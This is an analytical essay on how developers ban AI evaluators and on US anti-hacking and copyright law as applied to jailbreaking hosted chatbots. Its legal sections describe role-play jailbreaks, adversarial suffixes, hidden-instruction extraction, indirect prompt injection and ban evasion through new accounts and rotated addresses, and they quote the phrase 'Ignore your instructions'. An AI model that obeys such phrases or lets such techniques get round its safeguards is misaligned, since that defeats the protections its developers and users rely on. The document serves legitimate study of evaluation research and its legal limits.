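In September 2026 Anthropic published a misuse report that described five cases of biological research on dangerous pathogens, in which it had closed the accounts involved over the previous eight months. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, says that in every case Anthropic suspected either a link to the government or military of a country where it does not allow use, or a deliberate effort to hide the user's location or identity. One group used another company's platform to seek help with a grant application for a project that would repeatedly mutate chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in live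 animals. Anthropic blocked those requests. Another researcher, studying how to make bird flu more dangerous to mammals, got only clerical help, from Anthropic's weakest class of models.

Anthropic did not establish that any of the scientists it blocked meant harm, and it acknowledged that their work might have served vaccine research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that sensitive research combined with concealment was enough for Anthropic to block them. One user had reached Claude from an unsupported region through virtual machines in the United States, using an automatically generated account.

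Closing these accounts on suspicion seems defensible, given the harm a mistake could cause. But some of the same signals would fit an evaluator. An auditor testing whether Claude treats users in different countries differently might route her traffic through several of them and set up accounts that are not in her name. If she also asked about viruses, she would resemble the people Anthropic banned, and she could not prove her intentions from inside the conversation.

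The November 2026 reports about OpenAI concern reverse engineering of household devices, not of OpenAI's model. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, an X user said OpenAI had banned him under its cyber abuse rules after he used its coding tool, Codex, to examine Samsung televisions. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported warnings and refusals over similar work, but not bans. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that nobody should lose an account just for reverse-engineering a device. He called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them.

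This evidence is thin because it is one user's account of a single ban, although the engineer's reply makes it more believable that such errors occurred. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had faced similar restrictions, said they were pushing him towards using his own hardware and other models. He used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor. An evaluator studying OpenAI's model cannot substitute another model in this way.

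Google's case became the best known because a Google account may hold someone's email, photographs and documents. In February 2026, Google blocked Antigravity, its coding tool, for people who had connected it to outside software agents such as OpenClaw, but left its other services open to them. Techzine's *Google grijpt in bij zwaar gebruik van Antigravity en Gemini* reports that those blocked included customers on plans of up to $250 a month, who said they had stayed within their quotas and received no clear warning. Google said the practice overloaded its machines.

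At the end of November, a developer called Noah wrote on X that he had lost his whole Google account while using Antigravity. TechRadar's *'I'm not risking my Gmail account'* links the losses of access to false alarms about third-party coding tools, and describes a largely automated appeals process that did not tell users what they had done wrong. Google said that Noah's suspension was a mistake by its anti-hijacking systems and had nothing to do with AI use, and that users who break the rules for Gemini or Antigravity normally lose access only to that service. Outsiders cannot check why Google's system suspended Noah, but the February suspensions fit Google's description of its usual practice.

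Google revised Antigravity's terms on 1 December. TecnoAndroid's *Google Antigravity, i ban non colpiranno più l'account Google* explains that a violation can now lead only to suspension from Antigravity, with a right to appeal and no effect on the rest of the Google account. The new terms still forbid users from extracting their login credentials for use in other software or using Antigravity as a relay for somebody else's agent. They expressly permit running the unmodified tool from a script, without its usual interface. That should help anyone who wants to benchmark Antigravity, though Google wrote the change for developers.

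That protection does not extend to the consumer version of Gemini or to Gmail, Photos and Drive. Their terms still allow Google to suspend other services after a serious violation, according to ASCII.jp's *Googleアカウント1回の違反で全停止の問題に進展？* (2026), although Google says it does not normally do this. A researcher planning to jailbreak Gemini would be wise to use an account that holds nothing she needs.

Google also says that false positives are rare, but they can be rare among all users and still common among evaluators. Suppose, for example, that a service has ten million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people planning harm and 100 to evaluators who send the same kinds of prompt. A filter flags 90% of the accounts that send such prompts and 0.01% of all the others. It flags 900 attackers, about 1,000 ordinary users and 90 evaluators, so it wrongly flags about one in 9,000 innocent users overall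 but nine in ten evaluators. Making the filter less sensitive would spare some evaluators but let through a similar share of attackers. To tell the two groups apart, the developer needs information that is not in the prompts, such as who the tester is and what she intends to do with the results.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people abandon research, narrow it or leave it unpublished for fear of consequences. It is difficult to document because the main evidence would be studies that were never carried out or never published.

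According to Longpre and colleagues, many AI researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try a method and then stay within that precedent. Some choose milder attacks, or test text when images would reveal more. Others share sensitive results only with close contacts, so fewer people can check them.

These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The paper does not report how many people took part or how many described each problem. The authors call the sample imperfect because it leaves out researchers who never started or whom legal uncertainty had already deterred, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the participants were arguing for protections that would benefit them, which could lead them to overstate it. The discussions are good evidence that some people who test models have these worries, but they provide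 almost no basis for estimating how common the worries are.

The paper also contains some evidence on the other side. It cites a long list of published jailbreaks, many of them against OpenAI's models, and says that the company's enforcement of its usage policies was often lax. Fear of suspension clearly has not stopped the field. If it has an effect, it more likely influences which tests researchers choose and how large they make them.

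In *Masterkey*, a paper presented at a security conference in February 2024, Deng, Liu and colleagues automatically generated jailbreaks and tested them on commercial chatbots. The Hacking Policy Council quotes them as saying that they "only conducted a small experiment" because of rate limits and the risk of account suspension. This is stronger evidence than a general statement of concern because the researchers were explaining a specific decision in their own study. But it is only one sentence in one paper, and rate limits alone might have kept the experiment small.

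The Council also points to an open letter, signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals, saying that independent researchers feared legal risks. Signing the letter shows agreement with it but does not show that the signer dropped a project. The memorandum does not independently confirm what Longpre and colleagues wrote, because Longpre and one of his co-authors represented the academics at the meeting it records.

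The consumer health chatbot study by Gorijavolu and colleagues is weaker evidence about account suspension than it may seem. They list account termination, blocked internet addresses and legal threats as possible responses to large-scale testing, but they take these from earlier work on web scraping. They report no suspension of their own and do not say how many conversations they had to give up. The obstacles they document are mostly technical and would hinder even a researcher who did not fear these responses.

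Surveys exist for neighbouring fields. In December 2016, a working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a survey of 414 security researchers. Sixty percent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally coordinated disclosure in some form, so the fear had not changed most people's usual behaviour. The question was about legal action and disclosure, not about losing an account or giving up a test.

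In September 2023, at the request of Reuters, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 social media researchers from academia and civil society. They reported 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data. The total of 104 counts projects, not people, though some coverage reported that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of Elon Musk's lawyers. X had also ended free access to its data earlier that year, and many projects probably stopped because researchers could not afford to continue. The survey is the most useful model for a study of AI evaluators because it covered abandoned work, but its respondents belonged to or were in touch with a group that campaigns for access.

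Nobody has published a count of researchers suspended for testing AI models. Longpre and colleagues name four companies but give no number of cases, and a total would mean little unless we also knew how many researchers ran similar tests undisturbed. It is also unclear how many suspended researchers appealed, how many got their accounts back, and how long that took. No published survey has measured how many planned AI evaluations people dropped because they feared suspension.

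Developers know how many accounts they close and how many users appeal, but they can't tell which of these users are researchers unless the researchers say so. A survey of everyone who had published on AI safety in a given period could find out what research they had decided not to do, and whether the reason was fear of a ban or cost, rate limits or lack of time. It would still miss people who gave up before publishing anything.

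## Whether probing a model counts as unauthorized access to a computer

In the United States, a researcher who breaks a developer's rules may also risk liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Jailbreaking a model through one's own paid account probably does not violate the act, although legal scholars disagree and no court appears to have decided the question. Returning under another name after a ban is much riskier.

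*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats the Act as a cautionary example of sweeping technology legislation. Congress passed the Act in 1986 to target skilled criminals who broke into computerized files. It originally protected only certain financial information from such intrusions, but it now covers information on practically every computer connected to the internet, including the machines that run hosted AI models.

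### What the Act prohibits

The main provision for evaluators is section 1030(a)(2)(C) (text on govinfo). It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. Someone acts without authorization if she has no permission to use the computer at all. She exceeds authorized access if she may use the computer but obtains or alters information there that she is not entitled to.

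Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prosecutors do not have to prove that an evaluator meant harm. Good intentions are therefore no defense, as Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar explain in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 paper on manipulating language models. A first offense normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

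Section 1030(a)(5)(A) applies to someone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. Even a person authorized to use the computer can violate it. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. According to Albert and colleagues, courts generally don't count the mere disclosure of secrets as damage, so a prompt that reveals a model's hidden instructions would not qualify, but one that made the service unavailable to other customers might. In a case they cite, a union's campaign of calls and emails disrupted a homebuilder's communications, and an appeals court accepted this as damage.

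Two neighboring provisions cover people who access a computer without authorization and cause harm they did not intend. Albert and colleagues suggest that under one of them, section 1030(a)(5)(C), a developer's costs might be enough for liability even if its system suffered no damage. This seems mistaken, because the current text requires "damage and loss".

A developer can also sue under the Act for money or an order to stop, but it usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the violation, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because the service was interrupted. Fifty hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would reach the threshold, so a company that investigates seriously may meet it easily. In January 2025, however, a federal judge in Delaware overturned a jury's verdict against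 Booking.com because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 in losses from unauthorized access to its website.

The cost of repairing a flaw that a researcher found is harder to claim, because the definition of loss covers restoring a system to its condition before the offense, and the flaw was already there. Revenue lost when customers leave after reading an unfavorable evaluation does not clearly count as loss either, unless they left because the service went down.

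### How courts decide who has authorization

Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether someone could exceed authorized access merely by breaking a rule on how to use a computer. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Albert, Penney, Siva Kumar and others, warned that testing a system in violation of its terms of service might be enough. The risk depended partly on where the developer sued.

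The leading case is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a license plate in a police database for money. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Act, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 6–3. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to him, such as files, folders or databases. A person who is allowed to obtain the information does not exceed authorized access by having an improper reason for doing so.

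The Court described this as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot access a computer, and either can or cannot access a particular area within it. In the opinion's example, an employee has access to Folder Y but not Folder X. Using information from Folder Y to draft a resume for a competing employer may breach company policy, but he violates the Act only if he takes information from Folder X.

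On this reasoning, a ban on asking a chatbot about weapons looks like a rule about how a customer may use a computer she is already allowed to access. Breaking it would be only a breach of contract. But in footnote 8 the Court declined to decide whether a gate has to be technological or could also be a contract or policy. Schneier (2021), in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found this confusing because he thought the ruling had just answered that question. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court rejected the government's interpretation, under which limits on access could come from any private agreement. A developer who argues that its terms of service are a gate can therefore cite the footnote, but most of the opinion weighs against that argument.

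The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had already considered the position of researchers in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, better known as *Sandvig v. Barr*. Academics wanted to test whether employment websites discriminated by race and gender. They planned to give the sites false information, which the terms of service forbade, and sued before starting because they feared prosecution. In 2020 the court concluded that breaking a site's terms would not violate the Act. *CFAA DMCA and Security Research* (2021), a set of class notes, reports that the court also reasoned that a researcher who creates an account with false details does not bypass an authentication gate, because the login is genuine and not stolen. The court dismissed the case as moot, since the planned research was lawful under the Act.

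This is the most helpful decision for evaluators who need several test identities. It does not bind other courts, though, and the sites had not banned the researchers who brought the case.

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* arose after LinkedIn, citing the Act, told the company hiQ to stop collecting data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a preliminary order that protected hiQ's access. It reasoned that public web pages probably have no gate to raise or lower, because anyone can read them without permission. This reasoning helps an evaluator only if the chatbot is open to people who have not logged in. hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claims. It accepted a $500,000 judgment and conceded liability under the Act over fake accounts that its contractors had used to reach password-protected pages. The settlement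 sets no precedent, but it shows that a favorable ruling on public pages gives little protection to someone who then logs in.

The same appeals court had taken a stricter view of password-protected pages in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users had given it permission to enter their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures changed addresses and continued. The court held that Power Ventures acted without authorization once it had received the letter, but said that a breach of the terms of use would not have been enough by itself. The cost of the time Facebook employees spent investigating and responding met the $5,000 threshold.

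*Van Buren* did not overrule this decision, but it made it less certain how much the letter matters. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that the Supreme Court did not fully resolve the disagreement among the lower courts. A court that required a technological barrier might give a letter no weight, because a letter is not code. But a developer who bans a customer usually disables her login as well, and can then cite both the letter and the disabled login.

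Courts have only begun to apply these cases to AI. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction because Perplexity had the customers' permission but probably lacked Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit then temporarily suspended the order. The case concerns an AI agent's access to a shopping website, so it does not settle whether someone may manipulate a model. But the judge's reasoning would make it risky for a banned researcher to continue through a colleague's account.

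### The dispute over jailbreaks

Kilovaty (2025) argues in *Hacking Generative AI* that prompt injection violates the Act. He uses the term for any prompt designed to get around restrictions on a model's output, including jailbreaks, while security specialists often reserve it for inputs that override a system's instructions. Albert and colleagues partly agree with him. They examine different kinds of prompt injection and find a "reasonable case" for liability in many of them, but not a definitive one.

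Kilovaty and Albert and colleagues agree that a carefully constructed prompt is an intentional act. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024), a shorter version of Kilovaty's argument, uses the example of an adversarial suffix, a string of letters and symbols that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Nobody is likely to type one by accident. They also take a broad view of what it means to obtain information. Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference whether a computer retrieves an answer from storage or generates it on the spot, and Albert and colleagues note that courts have probably counted merely observing data as obtaining it.

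They disagree about what counts as passing through a gate. Kilovaty points out that developers use code to separate permitted from forbidden content. In his view, someone who knowingly gets around that code does what *Van Buren* prohibits by reaching parts of the system that the developer did not authorize her to reach.

Albert and colleagues do not think this follows automatically. They ask whether the model, or the developer's hidden instructions, is a separate area from the prompt box, where a customer is allowed to type. She may exceed her access by using the box to reach a separate area, but not if the box and the model are one area.

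They find support in *Van Buren* for both answers to whether jailbreaking a model counts as unauthorized access. In some passages the Court writes of entering a part of the computer. By that standard, a jailbreaker who tricks a model into revealing information has not gained unauthorized access, because he never entered the part of the computer that holds it. Elsewhere the Court refers to obtaining information located in an area that is off limits, which might cover the jailbreaker even though he did not enter that area.

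The narrower reading seems more convincing for ordinary jailbreaks. A content filter controls what the model produces, whereas the folders in *Van Buren* were places that a person could or could not open. If a jailbroken model writes instructions for making a drug, it composes them in response to the prompt rather than retrieving them from a folder that was closed to the user. The case for liability is stronger for hidden instructions, which are a specific text that the developer keeps from customers, and stronger still if the prompt retrieves private records.

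Albert and colleagues also suggest that liability would expand if courts saw a language model as just a more powerful database with no separate areas. It is hard to see why, since a user authorized to enter the only area has no other area to enter without authorization. They may mean that someone with access only to the prompt box would be barred from the whole database, but then the prompt box and the database would be separate areas.

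Kilovaty's best analogy is SQL injection, a common attack on websites. The attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a name, and the website runs them and reveals or changes its records. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, a 2016 article that both sides cite, the law professor Orin Kerr treats such attacks as unauthorized and illegal. Kilovaty argues that a jailbreak should be treated the same way, because it too makes a system do something its code normally prevents.

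But a name field is not meant to receive commands, while a chatbot's prompt box is meant to receive instructions in ordinary language. SQL injection also typically exposes other people's records. The comparison therefore fits a prompt that extracts another customer's messages, but it is weak when a prompt only gets a model to write a rude poem.

Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a mere speed bump poses another difficulty, which Kilovaty acknowledges. Very simple rewording can get past many safeguards. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives the example of a model that refuses to write a password cracker but might comply when told to act as a cybersecurity teacher and give an example of one. It concludes that calling this hacking would be "a stretch". Safeguards have become harder to defeat since then, which somewhat strengthens Kilovaty's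 argument, but a stronger filter does not turn the model's answers into a separate area of the computer.

He proposes that prosecutors concentrate on serious cases, such as malicious code and sexual deepfakes, rather than charge everyone who jailbreaks a chatbot. He also suggests that the law may need to give more weight to the content generated and the user's state of mind. This offers evaluators only limited reassurance, because they often have to generate dangerous content to show that a safeguard fails, and they would be relying on prosecutors to recognize why they did it. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* rejected a broad reading that only prosecutors' discretion would have limited.

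A defendant could also invoke the First Amendment. Albert and colleagues think a court might read the damage provision narrowly to avoid punishing someone for typing an English sentence such as "Ignore your instructions". They admit that a court could instead treat a prompt as functional, like computer code, and give it less protection. They also discuss a 2008 case where Boston's transit authority claimed that a conference talk by MIT students about flaws in its ticket system would be an illegal transmission. The judge eventually indicated that this interpretation was too broad, but an earlier order had already kept the students from speaking at the conference.

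Evaluators of AI agents also use indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that this falls outside the Act, because the person who plants the text never passes through a gate and the agent has permission to read it. Albert and colleagues are less categorical but agree that it is difficult to establish who accessed what, and with what intent. A researcher seems fairly safe if she plants the text on her own page and sends only her own agent to read it, but if she leaves it where strangers' agents will find it, she may affect computers whose owners never agreed to take part.

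### OpenAI's claim that The New York Times hacked ChatGPT

In February 2024 OpenAI accused The New York Times of paying someone to hack its products. The newspaper had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and attached examples in which ChatGPT reproduced long passages from its articles. In a motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts and that the "deceptive prompts" violated its terms of use. The Times called the accusation false and said it had only prompted the model with the opening words of its own articles.

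The accusation drew attention because OpenAI used the word "hacked" for conduct that closely resembles an evaluation. To find out whether a model has memorized copyrighted text, a tester has to try to make it repeat some. Albert and colleagues cite the filing as evidence that developers may describe carefully chosen prompts as hacking.

OpenAI did not bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in that motion and does not appear to have done so since. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the Times's secondary claims but let the main copyright claims proceed. He did not have to decide whether the Times had accessed OpenAI's systems without authorization. The episode therefore offers little legal guidance, but it shows what a developer's lawyers may allege when embarrassing outputs are used as evidence.

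### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the department's definition, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, the researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

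Some AI testing fits this fairly well. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot reveal another customer's messages is looking for a conventional security flaw. A jailbreak may also qualify because it exposes a weakness in a safeguard, although a prosecutor could reply that a model is not insecure just because a user can get it to swear.

Tests for bias fit the definition less well. A model that recommends lower salaries for women may be perfectly secure, because the fault is in its output to an authorized user. The same is true of bad medical advice. The definition mentions safety only in describing how researchers should use their results, so they must still have been looking for a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues addressed this gap in their own proposal by widening the definition to cover any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally forbids.

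The gap matters less for a researcher who asks ordinary questions about salaries through a valid account, because she has probably not violated the Act. The policy also tells prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms, and the department gave fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example. The gap becomes important when a bias study goes further, such as by continuing after a ban. The department considered a person to lose authorization if she receives and understands an unambiguous written demand to stop.

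The policy guides only federal prosecutors. A developer can still bring a civil claim, and state prosecutors can use their own states' computer crime laws. The department could withdraw the policy without congressional approval, as Albert and colleagues warn. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so in principle someone could run a test while the policy protects her and face charges after it is withdrawn.

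### False names and fraud

Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, describe planning a study of online age checks in which participants would wear simple disguises and show various identity cards. They took care to avoid unauthorized access to any computer, but then realized that presenting false information might itself break the law. They argue that researchers have wrongly come to believe that most of their remaining legal risks are civil.

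The main federal offense is wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by lying over the internet or another network. The lie must be material, meaning important enough to influence the other party's decision, and the maximum sentence is normally 20 years. Xiao and colleagues define deception broadly to include false names, false email addresses and misleading prompts to a language model. But not all deception is fraud. A researcher who tells a chatbot that she is a nurse in order to study its answers is not trying to cheat anyone out of property.

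She would be more exposed if she invented ten customers to collect ten sets of free API credits, because she would be lying to get something the developer sells. Paying the full price reduces the risk but may not remove it. In *Kousisis v. United States* (May 2025), the Supreme Court held that a person can commit wire fraud by using a material lie to induce a transaction, even without intending to cause the victim an economic loss. For most customers, the name on a $20 subscription is hardly material, but it may be if the developer has banned the real person. Using fake or altered government documents is much riskier, since separate laws may make it a crime even when the researcher means no harm.

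### A worked example

Suppose a graduate student buys an ordinary account in her own name, sends a chatbot 300 jailbreak prompts, gets past the safeguards and saves the answers. She has breached the usage policy, but her risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is low because her login worked and she used the same prompt box as everyone else. Kilovaty would say she has already violated the Act, though hers is not among the serious cases he wants prosecutors to pursue. If some of her prompts are meant to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, the risk is somewhat higher because she is seeking a particular text that the developer has withheld.

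She then sends requests faster than her plan allows. At first the service returns error messages and her script waits before trying again. This adds almost nothing to her risk under the Act, because a rate limit restricts how often she may use the model but doesn't close off any part of it. The risk becomes moderate if she spreads her requests over several internet addresses to disguise where they come from, since that looks more like defeating a technical barrier. For a damage claim under section 1030(a)(5)(A), she would also have to intentionally impair the service. A few thousand extra prompts are unlikely to impair a large developer's service, although millions might.

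The developer now bans her. If it tells her only that it has closed the account, she could argue that it has not forbidden her personally to use the service. If it tells her that she may not return under any account, that argument largely disappears.

The legal risk rises most when the evaluator opens a second account under another name after being banned. Her use of the service was probably authorized before the ban, but she now has to explain why it still is. She could cite *Sandvig* and argue that her new login is genuine, the service is open to the public, and only a contract keeps her out. The developer would cite *Power Ventures* and argue that it withdrew her permission and she knew it. A civil claim has a real chance of succeeding if the developer has spent $5,000 tracing her. Prosecution is less likely but now plausible, because a clear notice to stay away could satisfy the Justice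 Department's own test, and prosecutors might also argue that the false name was fraud. The artist Reid Southen took a similar risk when he kept opening Midjourney accounts after his first ban.

Finally, the student obtains another user's conversations. The risk is now high, and the earlier argument about whether a model has separate areas probably won't protect her. The developer divides its customers' data by account, much as an employer divides files into folders, and she can't claim a right to another customer's data. If she got the messages by typing prompts, she could still argue that she never entered another area, but few judges would want to accept that. She might face a maximum sentence of five years if the information is worth more than $5,000 or if taking it furthered a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy.

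How she obtained the data would matter a great deal. If the chatbot displayed a stranger's message without her looking for it, she did not obtain it intentionally. She would be wise to stop, keep only what she needs to describe the fault, and tell the developer. If she had deliberately exploited the fault and downloaded 500 conversations to show how serious it was, she would struggle to claim that she had designed the test to avoid harm. Security researchers usually avoid this problem by opening two accounts of their own and checking whether one can read the other's data. Midjourney allows each person only one account, so this precaution would breach its terms, although it would carry little risk under the Act if she had not yet been banned.

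## Whether bypassing a model's safeguards violates copyright's anti-circumvention rule

Getting past a chatbot's refusals might also violate section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In October 2024, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter, recommended against an exemption for AI researchers, mainly because she thought section 1201 probably did not apply to the research they had described (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

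### What section 1201 prohibits

The encryption on a film DVD is a standard example of an access control. Someone who breaks it without permission may violate section 1201 even if she never makes an illegal copy of the film. The statute defines circumvention broadly, as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a technical measure without the copyright owner's authority. But the measure must "effectively" control access, which means that in ordinary operation a user has to supply information or apply a process, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A login qualifies because it requires a password.

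The anti-circumvention rule understandably worried AI researchers. A hosted model runs inside software that copyright may protect, and the developer puts logins, usage limits and content filters in front of it. A researcher who gets around a filter has bypassed a safeguard, at least in the everyday sense.

A developer that sues under section 1201 can also seek damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention without proving that it lost any money. If a court treated each of 300 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, the researcher could owe at least $60,000, although the court could reduce the sum if the researcher had no reason to think she was breaking the law. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which would exclude most academics.

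Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention, on the Register's recommendation. Anyone may petition. Supporters submit evidence, opponents respond, and the Register consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. Under the standard of proof in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, the ban must be more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years. An exemption covers only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately prohibits distributing circumvention tools, and the Librarian cannot lift that prohibition.

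Security researchers have had an exemption from the anti-circumvention rule since 2015, but it requires them to work on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the computer's owner or operator. Someone testing a hosted model without the developer's consent has neither.

### The petition and its wording

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that he also wanted the permission to cover sharing findings and methods. Weiss proposed no regulatory wording, filed no opening comment and did not speak at the hearing, so other people shaped the request.

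The Hacking Policy Council, a firm called OpenPolicy, and HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, asked the Office to cover research on other harmful outputs as well as bias, such as sexual imagery and copies of copyrighted material. The Council first called this "alignment" research but switched to "trustworthiness" after a group of academics, including Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, suggested it as a better-known and broader term. Supporters feared that the existing security exemption would not cover tests for bias.

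The supporters' text borrowed a condition from the security exemption, so it covered only research on a lawfully acquired machine, or on a computer system with the authorization of its owner or operator. Read literally, it would have excluded most of the uninvited testing of hosted models that the supporters wanted to protect. Perlmutter pointed out that their complaint was about operators who refused permission, and that a researcher with permission would not need an exemption.

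The Joint Creators, a coalition of copyright owners, objected that the researchers had not identified which technical measures they needed to circumvent or how. The coalition's representative told the April 2024 hearing that the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". The organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that the exemption would reach disc players and televisions with AI features. ACT, a trade association for app developers, considered the proposal too vague and thought policymakers should deal with such a new technology elsewhere.

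The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office to stress the value of research into AI trustworthiness and safety. NTIA supported an exemption outright and wanted to remove the condition requiring the operator's permission, which would have extended the protection to uninvited evaluators. Perlmutter said she would have significant reservations about removing it, since researchers would be using other companies' servers without a legal right. Answering large numbers of prompts costs money, and she thought the expense might affect developers' ability to offer free or cheap services.

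### Why the Register recommended refusal

Perlmutter considered the researchers' work valuable and thought that if it copied anything copyrighted, the copying would probably be fair use, which copyright law permits. But the supporters also had to show that section 1201 was causing their difficulties, and she concluded that they had not.

The researchers had described developers that closed accounts, limited purchases, changed models without notice and withheld information. Developers can do all of this on their own machines regardless of section 1201, so an exemption would not have stopped them. Perlmutter quoted Longpre and colleagues' own safe harbor paper, which acknowledges that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

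Perlmutter also found no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. *Masterkey* had limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, but cited rate limits and the risk of suspension as the reasons. It had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Reid Southen had finished his Midjourney study using new accounts, and Perlmutter saw no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim.

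This reading of the evidence is fair, although researchers who drop a project rarely record which statute worried them. NTIA was more lenient and accepted the academics' general statements that section 1201 deterred them, separately from their fear of losing their accounts. It reasoned that the statute could still matter to people who were already breaking a contract, because the penalty for breach may be lower than the penalty for violating the statute.

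It was also unclear which copyrighted work the safeguards were supposed to protect, and Perlmutter did not resolve the question. She noted that nobody had conclusively established whether copyright protects AI models, and that chatbot users may never access the model itself, because other programs pass their prompts to it. A chatbot's answers are even less likely to be protected, because US copyright law requires a human author and generally does not cover text that a machine writes by itself. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a drug therefore blocks an answer that probably has no copyright.

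### New accounts and rate limits

Perlmutter had no doubt that a login is an access control and that hacking one, for example through a hidden back door, could violate section 1201. But the researchers had described using a different credit card and phone number to sign up again after a ban, or using a colleague's account. In both cases the login receives valid credentials and works as intended.

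Most federal trial courts that have considered the question agree that this is not circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), for instance, a court in New York rejected a section 1201 claim against a company that had entered a competitor's website with someone else's password. Perlmutter added in a footnote that finding the researchers' conduct outside section 1201 did not mean she approved of it.

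She did not think rate limits were effective access controls, because they require a user to send fewer requests rather than supply anything. A script that waits after an error message complies with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to write one.

The researchers had also mentioned rotating internet addresses. Perlmutter thought this was probably outside section 1201 too, but said the record was thin. She relied on a 2016 case in which a coupon website had blocked traffic from certain hosting companies and internet providers. The court held that the block did not effectively control access because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

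### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

Developers restrict a model's answers by filtering prompts and outputs, adding hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and training the model to refuse. In Perlmutter's view, none of these is an effective access control, because the user doesn't need a key. An almost endless variety of ordinary prompts will get an answer.

She also doubted that a jailbreak prompt circumvents these safeguards, since nothing in the record suggested that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. For example, if a chatbot refuses a question about malware but answers it as part of a role-play, the user has defeated the filter's purpose, but the filter is still running and has failed to catch the question.

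An adversarial suffix, the string of seemingly random text described earlier, is a harder case. Perlmutter considered it the example in the record "most akin to traditional circumvention", but she thought it might impair the model's safety training no more than a cleverly worded prompt does.

She was similarly doubtful about fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on their own data. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes by accident and with harmless data. A safeguard that customers can weaken by accident is unlikely to count as an effective control.

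NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about prompts that extract a model's hidden instructions. It argued that training a model to withhold the instructions is a technical measure that protects them, and that these prompts circumvent it. This is probably the best argument for liability, because people usually write the instructions and copyright may well protect them.

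It still fits the statute awkwardly. A lock normally opens for someone with the right key, but the developer intends no customer to have the instructions, and the researcher has only typed a question into the usual box. Perlmutter rejected NTIA's view in a single sentence that referred back to her general discussion of jailbreaks, so this point is less settled than the others.

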